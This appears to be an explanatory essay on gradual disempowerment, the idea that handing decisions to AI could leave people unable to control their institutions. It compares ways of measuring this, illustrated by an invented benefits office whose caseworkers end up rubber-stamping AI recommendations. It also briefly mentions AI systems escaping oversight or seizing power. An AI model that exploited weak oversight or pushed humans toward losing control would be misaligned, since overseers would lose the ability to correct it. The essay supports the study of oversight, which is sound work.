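# Which measure of human influence could cross a threshold of lost control

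## What it means to lose control by delegating decisions

In debates about AI, delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle themselves. Lenders use machine-learning models to approve or refuse credit, social media companies use them to remove posts, and welfare agencies use them to select claims for investigation. Organisations usually delegate for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed, and can often take the tasks back. Some researchers nonetheless argue that through many such steps together, people could lose their influence over the institutions they live under and, past some point, be unable to regain it. They call this gradual disempowerment. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, in pieces such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

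Most discussion of losing control to AI concerns systems that escape oversight or seize power. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a review of definitions, distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive one, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It also distinguishes a quick takeover from a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends at a trigger point. Delegation can produce the passive, slow kind. Whether it also has a trigger point is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

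### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Later work mostly builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures produce roughly what people want for two reasons. First, people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems cannot run without people, which gives whoever is in charge a reason to keep the population fed, educated and reasonably content, even where nobody gets a vote. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Kulveit and colleagues write that this dependence on people is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

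The mechanism is clearest in the case of the state. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the need for skilled workers and a motivated army has historically pushed them to fund schools and extend political rights. Police officers can also refuse orders, and the population can revolt. If AI systems came to generate most taxable income and do most of the policing and paperwork, all of these pressures on governments would weaken, even if no law changed and everyone could still vote.

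Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence rentier states, which live more on oil revenue or similar income than on taxes. Citizens who pay little tax engage less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. This comparison supports the claim that citizens lose influence as the state needs them less. It gives weaker support to the claim that they could lose all influence, because a rentier state still needs human soldiers and clerks. No state has yet been able to do without its people, so that part of the argument rests on reasoning alone.

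The argument does not depend on an AI system seeking power. Firms that keep a person in every decision lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues use the case of redistribution to argue that the different parts of society may not check each other. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can then buy what they need, but they have less political power because they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue.

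Living standards would be a poor guide to how much influence people have lost. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They struggle to meet basic needs only in absolute disempowerment.

### What "effectively irreversible" means

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. They offer no test for when this has happened, but they describe the loss as global and permanent. Humanity might be unable to recover, they say, because the process undermines the means by which people have corrected course before.

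The word "effectively" can still be read in two ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adopts the strict reading, under which permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. Dependence, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control do not qualify. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a "reversibility threshold" based on cost, past which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild lost human capacity because doing so would take more investment than any institution could rationally justify. An agency that could retrain its staff, but only at a price no government would pay, has met the second definition but possibly not the first. Anyone who reports that a loss is irreversible should specify which definition they are using.

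Nobody has established where either threshold lies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some metrics, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they list the thresholds as an open research question. Well over a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

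A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, raises a different problem, which is that Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes institutions now serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. A wrong estimate of that starting point would distort every conclusion that depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that institutions satisfy people completely, which protects their general argument but does not help in assessing a particular case. If an agency ignored complaints before it bought any software, people had less influence over it to lose, and an assessor who skips the baseline will blame AI for a weakness that was already there.

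### Whose control, and over what

"Influence" is a loose term for something one hopes to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise one, "control", which it defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. Someone who hopes to win the lottery is not in control of winning, because nothing they can do without cheating makes it reliable. Nor is anyone in control of the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do.

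To be in control in this sense, a person or group must be able to set goals and revise them as circumstances change. They also need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to handle the situations they face. If they rely on others, those others must have goals compatible enough with their own. A failure in any of these reduces their control, and no one else necessarily gains the control they lose.

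Chin and colleagues give the payments company Klarna as one example. Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it slowed its hiring. The assistant handled routine questions quickly, but service on unusual cases got much worse. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna had lost some of its ability to deliver good service, although the AI had gained no power over the company. Klarna could reverse course, at least in part because there were still people to hire.

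In this account, control always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. If a delivery driver steals the load, the driver controls the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. If one truck breaks down, the company loses control of that truck but may still deliver on time with another. Chin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the *Titanic*. If only four compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost those compartments but probably kept the ship, which they lost because five flooded. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers, though they would have lost their luggage and reached New York late.

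The claim that "humans are losing control" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and which goal. For example, automating welfare decisions may give a minister firmer control of the budget but leave claimants with less chance of getting a wrong decision changed.

The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that a person who misses a train, or a government that loses an election, has lost control of something, so the definition alone is not enough to identify a catastrophe. To do that, they ask whether people can recover from the failure. Answering that question requires evidence about the particular function, its staff and its users.

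### An invented example: the benefits office

A single invented case makes it easier to compare ways of measuring the loss of control. A benefits office employs 100 caseworkers, who each decide 100 claims a month, for a total of 10,000. The office then begins to delegate claims to an AI system.

| | At the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims AI decides each month | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
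| Claims people decide each month | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Caseworkers who regularly decide claims unaided | 100 | 40 | 4 |

After four years the office has 12 caseworkers left, including the 4 who still decide claims unaided.

Three measures could describe what has happened to human influence here:

- **Decision share** is the fraction of decisions in a given area that AI makes, under a stated rule for counting and weighting them; if every claim counts equally, it is 50% after two years and 90% after four.
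- **Bargaining leverage** is what people can obtain from another party because it needs their cooperation or fears the costs they can impose; a strike by all the caseworkers would once have stopped every decision, and after four years it would hold up one in ten.
- **Take-back capacity** is the skill, staff, authority and means people retain to resume a delegated function; in this office it depends heavily on the few who still decide claims without help.

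Between the second year and the fourth, the number of claims that people decide falls to a fifth of its earlier level, while the number of caseworkers who practise unaided falls to a tenth. An assessor who tracked only the claims would underestimate how fast the number of practised caseworkers was falling.

The measures also relate to different parts of the theory. The explanation of why institutions serve people is mainly about leverage, because those in charge look after people whose cooperation they need. The warning that people might be unable to recover concerns take-back capacity. Decision share is easier to count than leverage or take-back capacity, but it has the weakest link to both parts of the theory, since an institution with a high share may or may not have a well-trained reserve of staff.

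### The shapes a loss can take

A graph of the influence people keep against the amount they delegate can take several shapes.

In a **continuous** loss, each small increase in delegation reduces human influence by a small amount. On a graph of influence against delegation, the line slopes down to the right. If the loss is also reversible, people who take back some of the work regain the influence they had before they delegated it.

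In a **stepwise** loss, more delegation changes almost nothing until it reaches certain points, where control drops suddenly. The *Titanic*, for example, could stay afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. A sudden drop can still be reversible. A committee that falls one member short of its quorum can vote again once it appoints a replacement.

A **one-way** loss, or ratchet, does not reverse when its cause is removed. On a graph of human influence against delegation, influence falls as delegation rises and stays low when delegation falls again. For example, an office that takes claims back from an AI system after its last experienced caseworker has left can no longer decide them well.

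Hysteresis falls between full reversal and none. A system with hysteresis returns to its old state only under conditions more favourable than those under which it left. In ecology, Suding and Hobbs (2009) use the term for systems whose path of recovery differs from their path of decline. For example, a shallow lake that fertiliser run-off has turned murky may stay murky after the run-off drops back to the level at which the water was once clear. Some researchers expect human skills to behave similarly, and *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a sudden loss of skill followed by a far slower recovery.

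Discussions of gradual disempowerment often conflate the speed of a loss of control with its reversibility, but a sudden loss may be easy to repair and a slow one may be permanent. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Krook predicted in 2025 a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy. In Krook's version, the decline ends at a tipping point where humanity loses control of society to AI systems, though a decline could be irrevocable without one.

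### Two things people call a threshold

A measure can change smoothly and still cross a threshold that matters. Conservation biologists have faced the same confusion, and *Structured decision making as a conceptual framework to identify thresholds* (Martin, Runge and colleagues, 2009) offers a useful way to resolve it.

Some thresholds depend on how the system itself behaves, and others on what people value. If the share of suitable habitat in a landscape falls slightly below a critical value, the proportion of it that a species occupies in the long run can drop from a positive figure to zero, whether or not anyone cares about the species. Now suppose the managers of a national park want visitors to have a 10% chance of seeing a certain animal, and work out how large a population this requires. Nothing special happens to the animals when their number falls below that figure, but the park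 no longer meets its managers' goal. Martin and colleagues call this a utility threshold. They distinguish it from the decision threshold, the point at which managers ought to act, which often has to come well before the harm begins.

In the benefits office, the number of caseworkers who decide claims unaided could fall from 100 to 4 one resignation at a time. Suppose the AI system fails for a month. With 100 practised caseworkers, the office can decide all the most urgent claims by hand if staff work overtime. Below some number it cannot, and people are left unable to pay their rent. A chart of staff numbers would show no break at that point. To find it, the assessor has to know which claims are urgent and how long a claimant can go without money.

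## Deciding which harm the measure should detect

An assessor has to name the harm before choosing a measure. A benefits office that delegates claims to an AI system may pay them faster and with fewer mistakes, but it may also be unable to run without the system, or depend on a supplier that can change the rules at will. Someone who cares only about late payments would call this an improvement, even though the office may be less able to cope with the next failure.

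Four harms matter most here, and each calls for different evidence.

| Harm | What a measure has to register | Evidence in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Worse outcomes now | The quality of results, whoever produces them | Wrong refusals and late payments |
| Loss of the ability to correct later mistakes | What people could do if something went wrong | Whether staff notice errors, may overrule them and could decide claims by hand |
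| Being at another's mercy, even if treated well | What another party could do to people unchecked | Whether the supplier could change the rules without anyone's consent |
| Permanent loss of humanity's say over its future | Human influence over the direction of society, and the chance of restoring it | Very little from one office; the evidence has to come from institutions across society |

One of these harms can grow while another shrinks. A system that catches most of the caseworkers' errors improves results now, but caseworkers who stop checking for errors become less able to catch the system's own. Measures of outcomes also miss lost influence when someone else keeps producing the good results. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes this point about measures of which states of the world remain reachable. These measures don't change when a good state is still possible but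 a bystander can no longer bring it about.

### Power that goes unused

Every harm in the table except worse outcomes concerns what someone could do, whether or not they ever do it. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether an unused ability counts as power.

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, points out that the political scientist Robert Dahl described power in two ways in one 1957 article. Dahl first described it as an ability, A's capacity to get B to act differently, and then as an event, A's successful attempt to do so. His research followed the second idea. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied decisions in New Haven about urban renewal, schools and party nominations. He recorded who proposed the options that won, who vetoed other people's options and whose proposals failed, then ranked the participants by their share of the successes. Different groups won on different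 issues, which Dahl and his colleagues took as evidence that no single elite ruled the city.

Lukes objects that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use. He calls reducing power to its use the "exercise fallacy" and concedes that he committed it in his own 1974 definition. He also warns against a "vehicle fallacy", which equates power with resources. The United States had far stronger forces in Vietnam but still could not get the result it wanted. A benefits office would commit this second fallacy if it treated its procedure manuals as proof that its staff could decide claims by hand.

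A simple count of decisions would rank a prisoner who chooses when to read, exercise, write letters and sleep above a ruler who delegates every decision but can dismiss any minister. Dahl counted only disputed decisions on important issues, so his method would not have overrated the prisoner, but it could still have missed the ruler's power. If ministers guess what the ruler wants and do it, the ruler never has to propose or veto anything and so has no successes to record. Treating power as a capacity gives a sensible answer in both cases, because the ruler could change any policy by replacing the minister in charge of it, while the prisoner could not leave.

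Capacity is harder to check than use, though. On a podcast that Robert Wilbin posted, David Duvenaud asked how kings who once had absolute power became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. The ruler who delegates everything could also become a figurehead without noticing, since nobody learns whether the ministers would obey a dismissal until the ruler attempts one. Dahl fairly complained that writers who believed an elite ran America had never seriously tested the idea on specific decisions. Lukes accepts that using power is evidence of having it. It makes sense, then, to measure capacity and to treat its occasional use as the best evidence. A ruler who dismissed a minister last year has given better evidence of capacity than one who hasn't tried to dismiss anyone for thirty years.

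Lukes also distinguishes an ability that someone has only under current circumstances from one that would survive a change in them. The ruler might be able to dismiss ministers while the army is content but not during a mutiny. People who want to correct mistakes need the second kind, because they may discover the mistake during a crisis.

### Good results without influence

People can also get what they want without having any influence over it. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, examine a set of definitions by the political theorist Brian Barry that separates the two. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability:

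- luck = P(desired outcome | no attempt)
- decisiveness = P(desired outcome | attempt) − luck

Suppose that before the benefits office delegated anything, 80% of people with valid claims received their money without complaining, and 95% received it if they complained. Their luck was 0.80, and their decisiveness, the difference that complaining made, was 0.15. Now suppose the AI system pays 97% of valid claims and complaints have no effect. Luck has risen to 0.97 and decisiveness has fallen to zero. Claimants are now more likely to be paid than even those who complained used to be. A measure of influence would therefore show a total loss even as a measure of outcomes improved.

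In Barry's account, people have more power the more opposition they can overcome. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, defines power by imagining that everyone else's preferences change and nothing else does. For the office, the test is whether it would still pay valid claims if both the minister and the supplier wanted to cut spending. If the claimants depend on those two being generous, they are lucky rather than powerful.

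Dowding adds that some groups are "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without any effort. His example is capitalists, who rarely have to fight socialism because electoral pressures already stop governments from attempting it. Lukes and Haglund argue that business owners constrain politicians simply by running their businesses, and that the Scandinavian countries show that the distribution of power is a political choice. They therefore reject the label "lucky", which they say hides that choice.

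This dispute matters for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after people partly because they need them. Most people receive this benefit without trying to get it. Dowding would call it power only if people could respond when someone challenged their interests. Lukes and Haglund would look for power even where no open challenge had occurred. Past conflicts are useful evidence on either view, because an assessor can find cases where officials and the public wanted different things and see who gave way.

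### Being at another's mercy

Some philosophers also regard someone else's unused power over you as a harm in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit, who understand political liberty as independence from arbitrary power and its opposite as domination. People under a kind and protective despot are still unfree in this sense, because they have no protection if the despot has a change of heart. Another entry in the encyclopedia describes free people as able to look others in the eye without fear or deference. On Pettit's account, someone's power to interfere in your choices does not dominate you if they can use it only on terms that you control.

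*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, explains that interference and domination can occur separately. A passenger who unknowingly takes your favourite seat on the Metro interferes with your plans but does you no injustice. People may also live mostly free of interference while remaining subject to someone else's unconditional authority.

A count of complaints or harmful incidents could not detect this kind of domination. Suppose the benefits office's supplier can change how the AI system weighs evidence but has never used that power against claimants. The count would be zero, yet the supplier would still dominate the claimants unless they or their representatives could stop a change. Better evidence would come from the contract, the appeal rules and whether anyone in the office can refuse an update.

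Not everyone accepts that unused power is a harm. *Digital Domination* acknowledges that some philosophers prefer to define freedom as the absence of interference. For them, the supplier's power would matter only to the extent that it made interference more likely. An assessor who agrees with them could leave domination out of the measure and focus on outcomes and the ability to correct mistakes.

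Gradual disempowerment raises a further difficulty because it may happen without a despot. Peter Morriss, whose work Lukes builds on, says we want a concept of power so that we can predict what others can do, assign responsibility and judge a society. For judging a society, he separates people who lack the power to meet their own needs from people who are in someone else's power. He thinks social arrangements that leave people powerless deserve criticism even if nobody intended the result.

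In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) disagree about whether such cases count as domination. They discuss housing markets in older American cities, where the separate actions of many renters, buyers, lenders and planners disadvantage the poor and racially oppressed groups. Lukes speaks of power only where identifiable people or groups could have made a difference, including those who could have acted but didn't. Hayward argues for including constraints that no one controls, provided they are significant, unequal and possible to remedy.

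If budget pressure leads every benefits office to automate, Lukes would look for a minister or regulator who could have prevented it. Hayward could describe the claimants as dominated even if no one could have. Anyone who reports domination should therefore name the party that holds the power, or say they are using Hayward's wider sense.

### Three forms of disempowerment, and when a loss is permanent

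Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI:

- **Domination**: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Bales contrasts this with a basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation**: people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance to get food and shelter or to form relationships.
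- **Disenfranchisement**: humans lack influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but all three terms describe conditions people could also reach through gradual delegation. These conditions need not occur together. For example, AI systems that became rich and hired people could have power over their workers while the workers lived comfortably. Systems with narrow goals would have little reason to steer civilisation.

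One party can gain abilities without another losing any. When a researcher develops a cure for cancer, both the researcher and the patients can do more. So the fact that AI systems can do more is not, on its own, evidence that people can do less.

Disenfranchisement is the harm closest to humanity losing its say over its future, but Bales counts influence through any human process, including the whims of one dictator. A measure based on this definition could show no loss if a single person used AI to rule everyone else. An assessor would therefore have to measure ordinary citizens' influence separately.

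Disenfranchisement can also be temporary. Under the strict definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way of ever regaining it. The paper uses separate quantities for how much influence people have and how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. The first, H, runs from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. The second, Q, is a conditional probability:

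Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence | a specified hazardous process)

The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − Q. If H is low and Q is high, people have little influence now but will probably recover it. If H is high and Q is low, they still have influence but will probably lose it permanently. Neither figure alone establishes that a permanent loss has already happened.

The paper offers no calibrated scale for H, and formal authority can be a misleading guide to it. A parliament, for example, may keep voting after its votes have stopped affecting anything. Permanence is even harder to establish, because failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. But an assessor can check whether ways to recover remain open by asking whether people can still overrule the AI system, whether a replacement exists, and whether some institution can revise the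 arrangement.

### Why adoption figures are not enough

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that counting how much people use AI does not show whether they are losing influence, because the count does not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would welcome the help. Having more options is not enough to show empowerment either, since someone given a remote control for the universe with no explanation of the buttons has not gained much power.

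The post recommends adding interviews and other studies of how people use AI in a given field to adoption figures. Assessors could ask whether people can predict what a system will do and whether they feel disempowered. They could also send human overseers examples that should be flagged and see how many get through. If a supervisor at the benefits office approved 98 out of 100 planted errors, the office would have little human oversight, even if a person signed every decision.

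A reply to the post warns that such tests would miss some institutional failures. A supervisor may spot an error and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to an organisation that is slow to respond. To measure the ability to correct mistakes, an assessor has to follow some errors through to a corrected decision.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades real conversations with the AI assistant Claude by their potential to disempower the user, rather than by the amount of use. For reliance, the grade is "none" if AI is one tool among many for the user, and "moderate" if the user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable. For value judgements, the grade is "none" if the AI helps users clarify their own values, and "moderate" if they regularly treat it as the arbiter of right and wrong.

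Two people who use AI equally often could receive different grades, and an adoption figure could not show that difference. But a conversation provides limited evidence of what a person can do without AI, and little evidence of whether an institution could manage without it.

### Whether there is any control to lose

Some critics object that people cannot lose control because they never had it, an argument Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021). The objection has some force against claims about civilisation as a whole. No person or government steers the world economy, and even a large majority of citizens in a democracy may be unable to make a particular company shut down a data centre quickly. An assessor who assumed that humanity used to be fully in control would exaggerate the loss.

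Chin and colleagues reply that control comes in degrees and exists at different levels, as in their *Titanic* example. Nobody controls the economy, but a town may control its water supply and a claimant may be able to win an appeal. People can lose these forms of control even if no one ever controlled civilisation.

The reply is less complete for humanity's say over its future, because humanity seldom acts as a single agent. Lukes allows that a group has power if it can coordinate well enough to act, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. An assessor would therefore need to compare how well people can still act together on that scale with how well they could before they delegated.

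### Four tests for a measure

Whatever harm an assessor chooses, a useful measure should pass four tests:

1. **It tracks the named harm.** A falling error rate is good evidence about outcomes, but it reveals nothing about whether a supplier could change the rules at will.
2. **It separates useful delegation from loss.** A ruler who can still dismiss ministers and one whose ministers would ignore the order may delegate the same number of decisions, so the measure should give them different scores.
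3. **Assessors can observe it in time.** Proof that a loss is permanent would come too late, but an office can check every few months whether its staff still catch planted errors.
4. **It is hard to game.** If the rules require a human signature on every decision, an office can comply by having one person approve thousands of them unread.

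## Counting the share of decisions that AI makes

Decision share looks like the easiest of the three measures to apply, but an assessor first has to decide what counts as one decision, how much weight it gets, and who made it when a person approved an AI recommendation. Different answers can give the same benefits office a share anywhere from 0% to 99%, so a published figure means little without its counting rule.

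### What counts as one decision

To handle a claim, a caseworker confirms the claimant's identity, checks their income, applies the eligibility rules, works out the amount and sets a payment date. An office could record this as one decision or five.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The study used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

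Any overall share would depend on how finely the work is divided into decisions. If a session had equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, Claude would have made 55% of them. If it had ten execution decisions for every planning decision, Claude would have made about 75%, even though people would have had the same say over what to build in both cases.

An assessor also has to decide whether leaving something alone counts as a decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a user's content. The platform must state whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. The database is an unusually detailed record of delegation, but it leaves out decisions to let a post stay up. Suppose a platform's software scans a million posts and removes 500 on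 its own, and moderators remove another 500. The automated share of removals is 50%. If no moderator looked at the remaining posts and the count includes them, the automated share is 99.95%.

The harm in question is usually a good guide to what should count as one decision. If the concern is that claimants cannot get mistakes corrected, each outcome that someone could appeal should count once. An award or a refusal would then be a decision, and an identity check would be a step towards one. A failure to act on a claim should count too, because it leaves the claimant without money, just as a refusal does.

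### How much each decision should weigh

Once the unit is fixed, a weighted share takes this form:

AI's share = sum of (weight × AI's part in the decision) ÷ sum of the weights

AI's part in a decision is 1 if AI made it, 0 if a person did, and a fraction if they shared it. If every decision has a weight of 1, a routine renewal counts as much as a claim from someone about to be evicted.

Offices could instead weight decisions by money, which they already record. Weighting by the amount paid would give refused claims no weight, because they result in no payment. Weighting by the amount claimed avoids that problem, but it still gives a small emergency payment less weight than a large one to somebody who could have waited. An assessor worried about hardship might prefer to weight claims by how soon the claimant will run out of money.

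Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that rely on weights of this kind without stating them. The fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI gives minor decisions no weight, and it requires definitions of "major" and "primarily". They also suggest tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which weights by money, and the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates, which excludes work that few people see. If a retailer's software places 10,000 stock orders a day while its board debates one merger, a plain count would show almost full automation, but a count of major decisions would show none.

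*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) offers AI companies a more detailed method. It proposes 14 metrics, one of which covers only high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would fill in a short survey whenever they signed off on such a decision. This keeps trivial decisions from outnumbering important ones in the count, but the company has to list the important decisions in advance and may leave out one that later matters a great deal.

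Rules are especially hard to combine with individual cases in a single share. An official who lowers the income limit for a benefit settles thousands of claims at once. If the rule were weighted to reflect that, individual claims would barely affect the combined share, so separate shares for rules and cases are clearer.

### Who decided when a person approved

European data protection law has had to address whether a human really made a decision, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

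Read literally, "solely" would let a company escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 rule this out by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would otherwise lack protection,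 because the lender might be unable to explain a score that the agency had no duty to explain.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning later the same month to a system much closer to the benefits office. The public employment service's algorithm estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups for support. A lower court had accepted that advisers made the final decision. The higher court sent the case back because the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. Those explanations may help an assessor judge how much a score influenced a decision.

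The lesson of these cases for counting is to look at how decisions are reached and give little weight to whose name is on them. The courts have not supplied a percentage, however, and frequent agreement with an AI's recommendations is imperfect evidence that a person deferred to them. A careful lender's decisions would usually match an accurate credit score, because both depend on the same debts and income. The assessor wants to know whether the person would have decided differently if the recommendation had been wrong.

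Many decisions are also made partly by people and partly by AI. In the survey that Chan and colleagues propose, staff could record whether AI produced the options that people chose from, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Staff would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it. These answers could supply the fractions in the weighted share, although converting a rating like "quite important" to a number like 0.6 would be arbitrary.

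Chan and colleagues note that researchers answering surveys may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and judged that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Chan and colleagues also propose listing the actions AI may take without approval. Such a list is easier to check than a survey, but they warn that where human approval is required, it may be perfunctory.

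### What AI companies have counted

The best-known published figures concern computer code. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar, respondents said that, on average, AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures come from different sources, cover different periods and define AI's contribution differently, so the gap between them cannot show how far Google is ahead of other companies.

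Anthropic's figure is higher. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in a Chinese financial news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the amount of code has grown that much, Claude's share of it doesn't measure how much of people's former work it does. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even a 90% share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. A commenter on another post there objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" at all, since a company with AI takes on different work.

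Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of its research and development as a whole, and released the results in September 2026 as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and organised them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

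The grades run from no AI involvement to fully autonomous operation. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at least collaborative. None of the work was fully autonomous. So Anthropic could truthfully have reported AI's share of its research as 0%, 26% or more than 90%, depending on how much AI involvement it took for work to count. The grading also relied on one of Anthropic's own models, which makes outside checks more important.

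Outsiders have been able to check the pace of the work better than the share of decisions that AI makes. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI's own help explained much of the increase. Anthropic gave them internal data over about 11 weeks, and they also interviewed staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have a rough estimate of the effect, but they cannot recalculate the share using their own counting rule.

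### The benefits office after four years

By year four, the office's records show AI deciding 9,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims and people deciding the other 1,000. Suppose the system also recommends a decision on each of those 1,000. Eight of the 12 remaining caseworkers approve 900 of these recommendations without checking them. The other four ignore the recommendations and still decide the last 100 claims themselves.

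| Counting rule | Decisions attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts equally, and an approval counts as the approver's decision | 9,000 of 10,000 claims | 90% |
| Every claim counts equally, and an unchecked approval counts as AI's decision | 9,900 of 10,000 claims | 99% |
| Claims weigh as much as the money claimed, and an approval counts as the approver's decision | 9,000 claims that carry 60% of the money | 60% |
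| Only the eligibility rules count | None, because officials write them all | 0% |

All four figures are correct, and each suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know how many claimants had a person look at their case needs the 99% figure. A finance minister who wants to know how much of the budget passes through the system would start with the 60% figure, then ask how it changes if unchecked approvals also count as AI decisions. The 0% figure is relevant to whether elected officials still set policy, as long as they understand how their rules affect claimants.

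The office could also change its figure without treating anyone differently. Suppose its managers counted five steps in every claim instead of one decision, and AI carried out four of the five even in the 1,000 claims that people decide. The plain share would rise from 90% to 98%. If they instead required a person to sign all 10,000 claims and counted each signature as an extra human decision, the share would fall to 45%, which would satisfy a regulator that had set a limit of 50%.

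### Telling review from rubber-stamping

An assessor can arrive at the 99% only by finding out that caseworkers approved 900 recommendations without checking them. The obvious statistic is the override rate, the fraction of recommendations that reviewers change. A rate close to zero should prompt questions, but it could mean either that the system is rarely wrong or that reviewers rarely check its recommendations.

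In two hypothetical offices, reviewers each overrule 18 of every 1,000 recommendations, all of them correctly, so both offices have an override rate of 1.8%. The system makes 20 errors per 1,000 recommendations in the first office and 180 in the second, so two errors get through in the first and 162 in the second.

The fraction of planted errors that reviewers catch can separate these cases. If reviewers never overrule a correct recommendation, and real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, then:

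estimated real errors = overrides of real recommendations ÷ fraction of planted errors caught

Eighteen overrides imply 20 real errors if reviewers catch 90% of errors, but 180 if they catch 10%. Small tests give only a rough estimate of this catch rate. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%.

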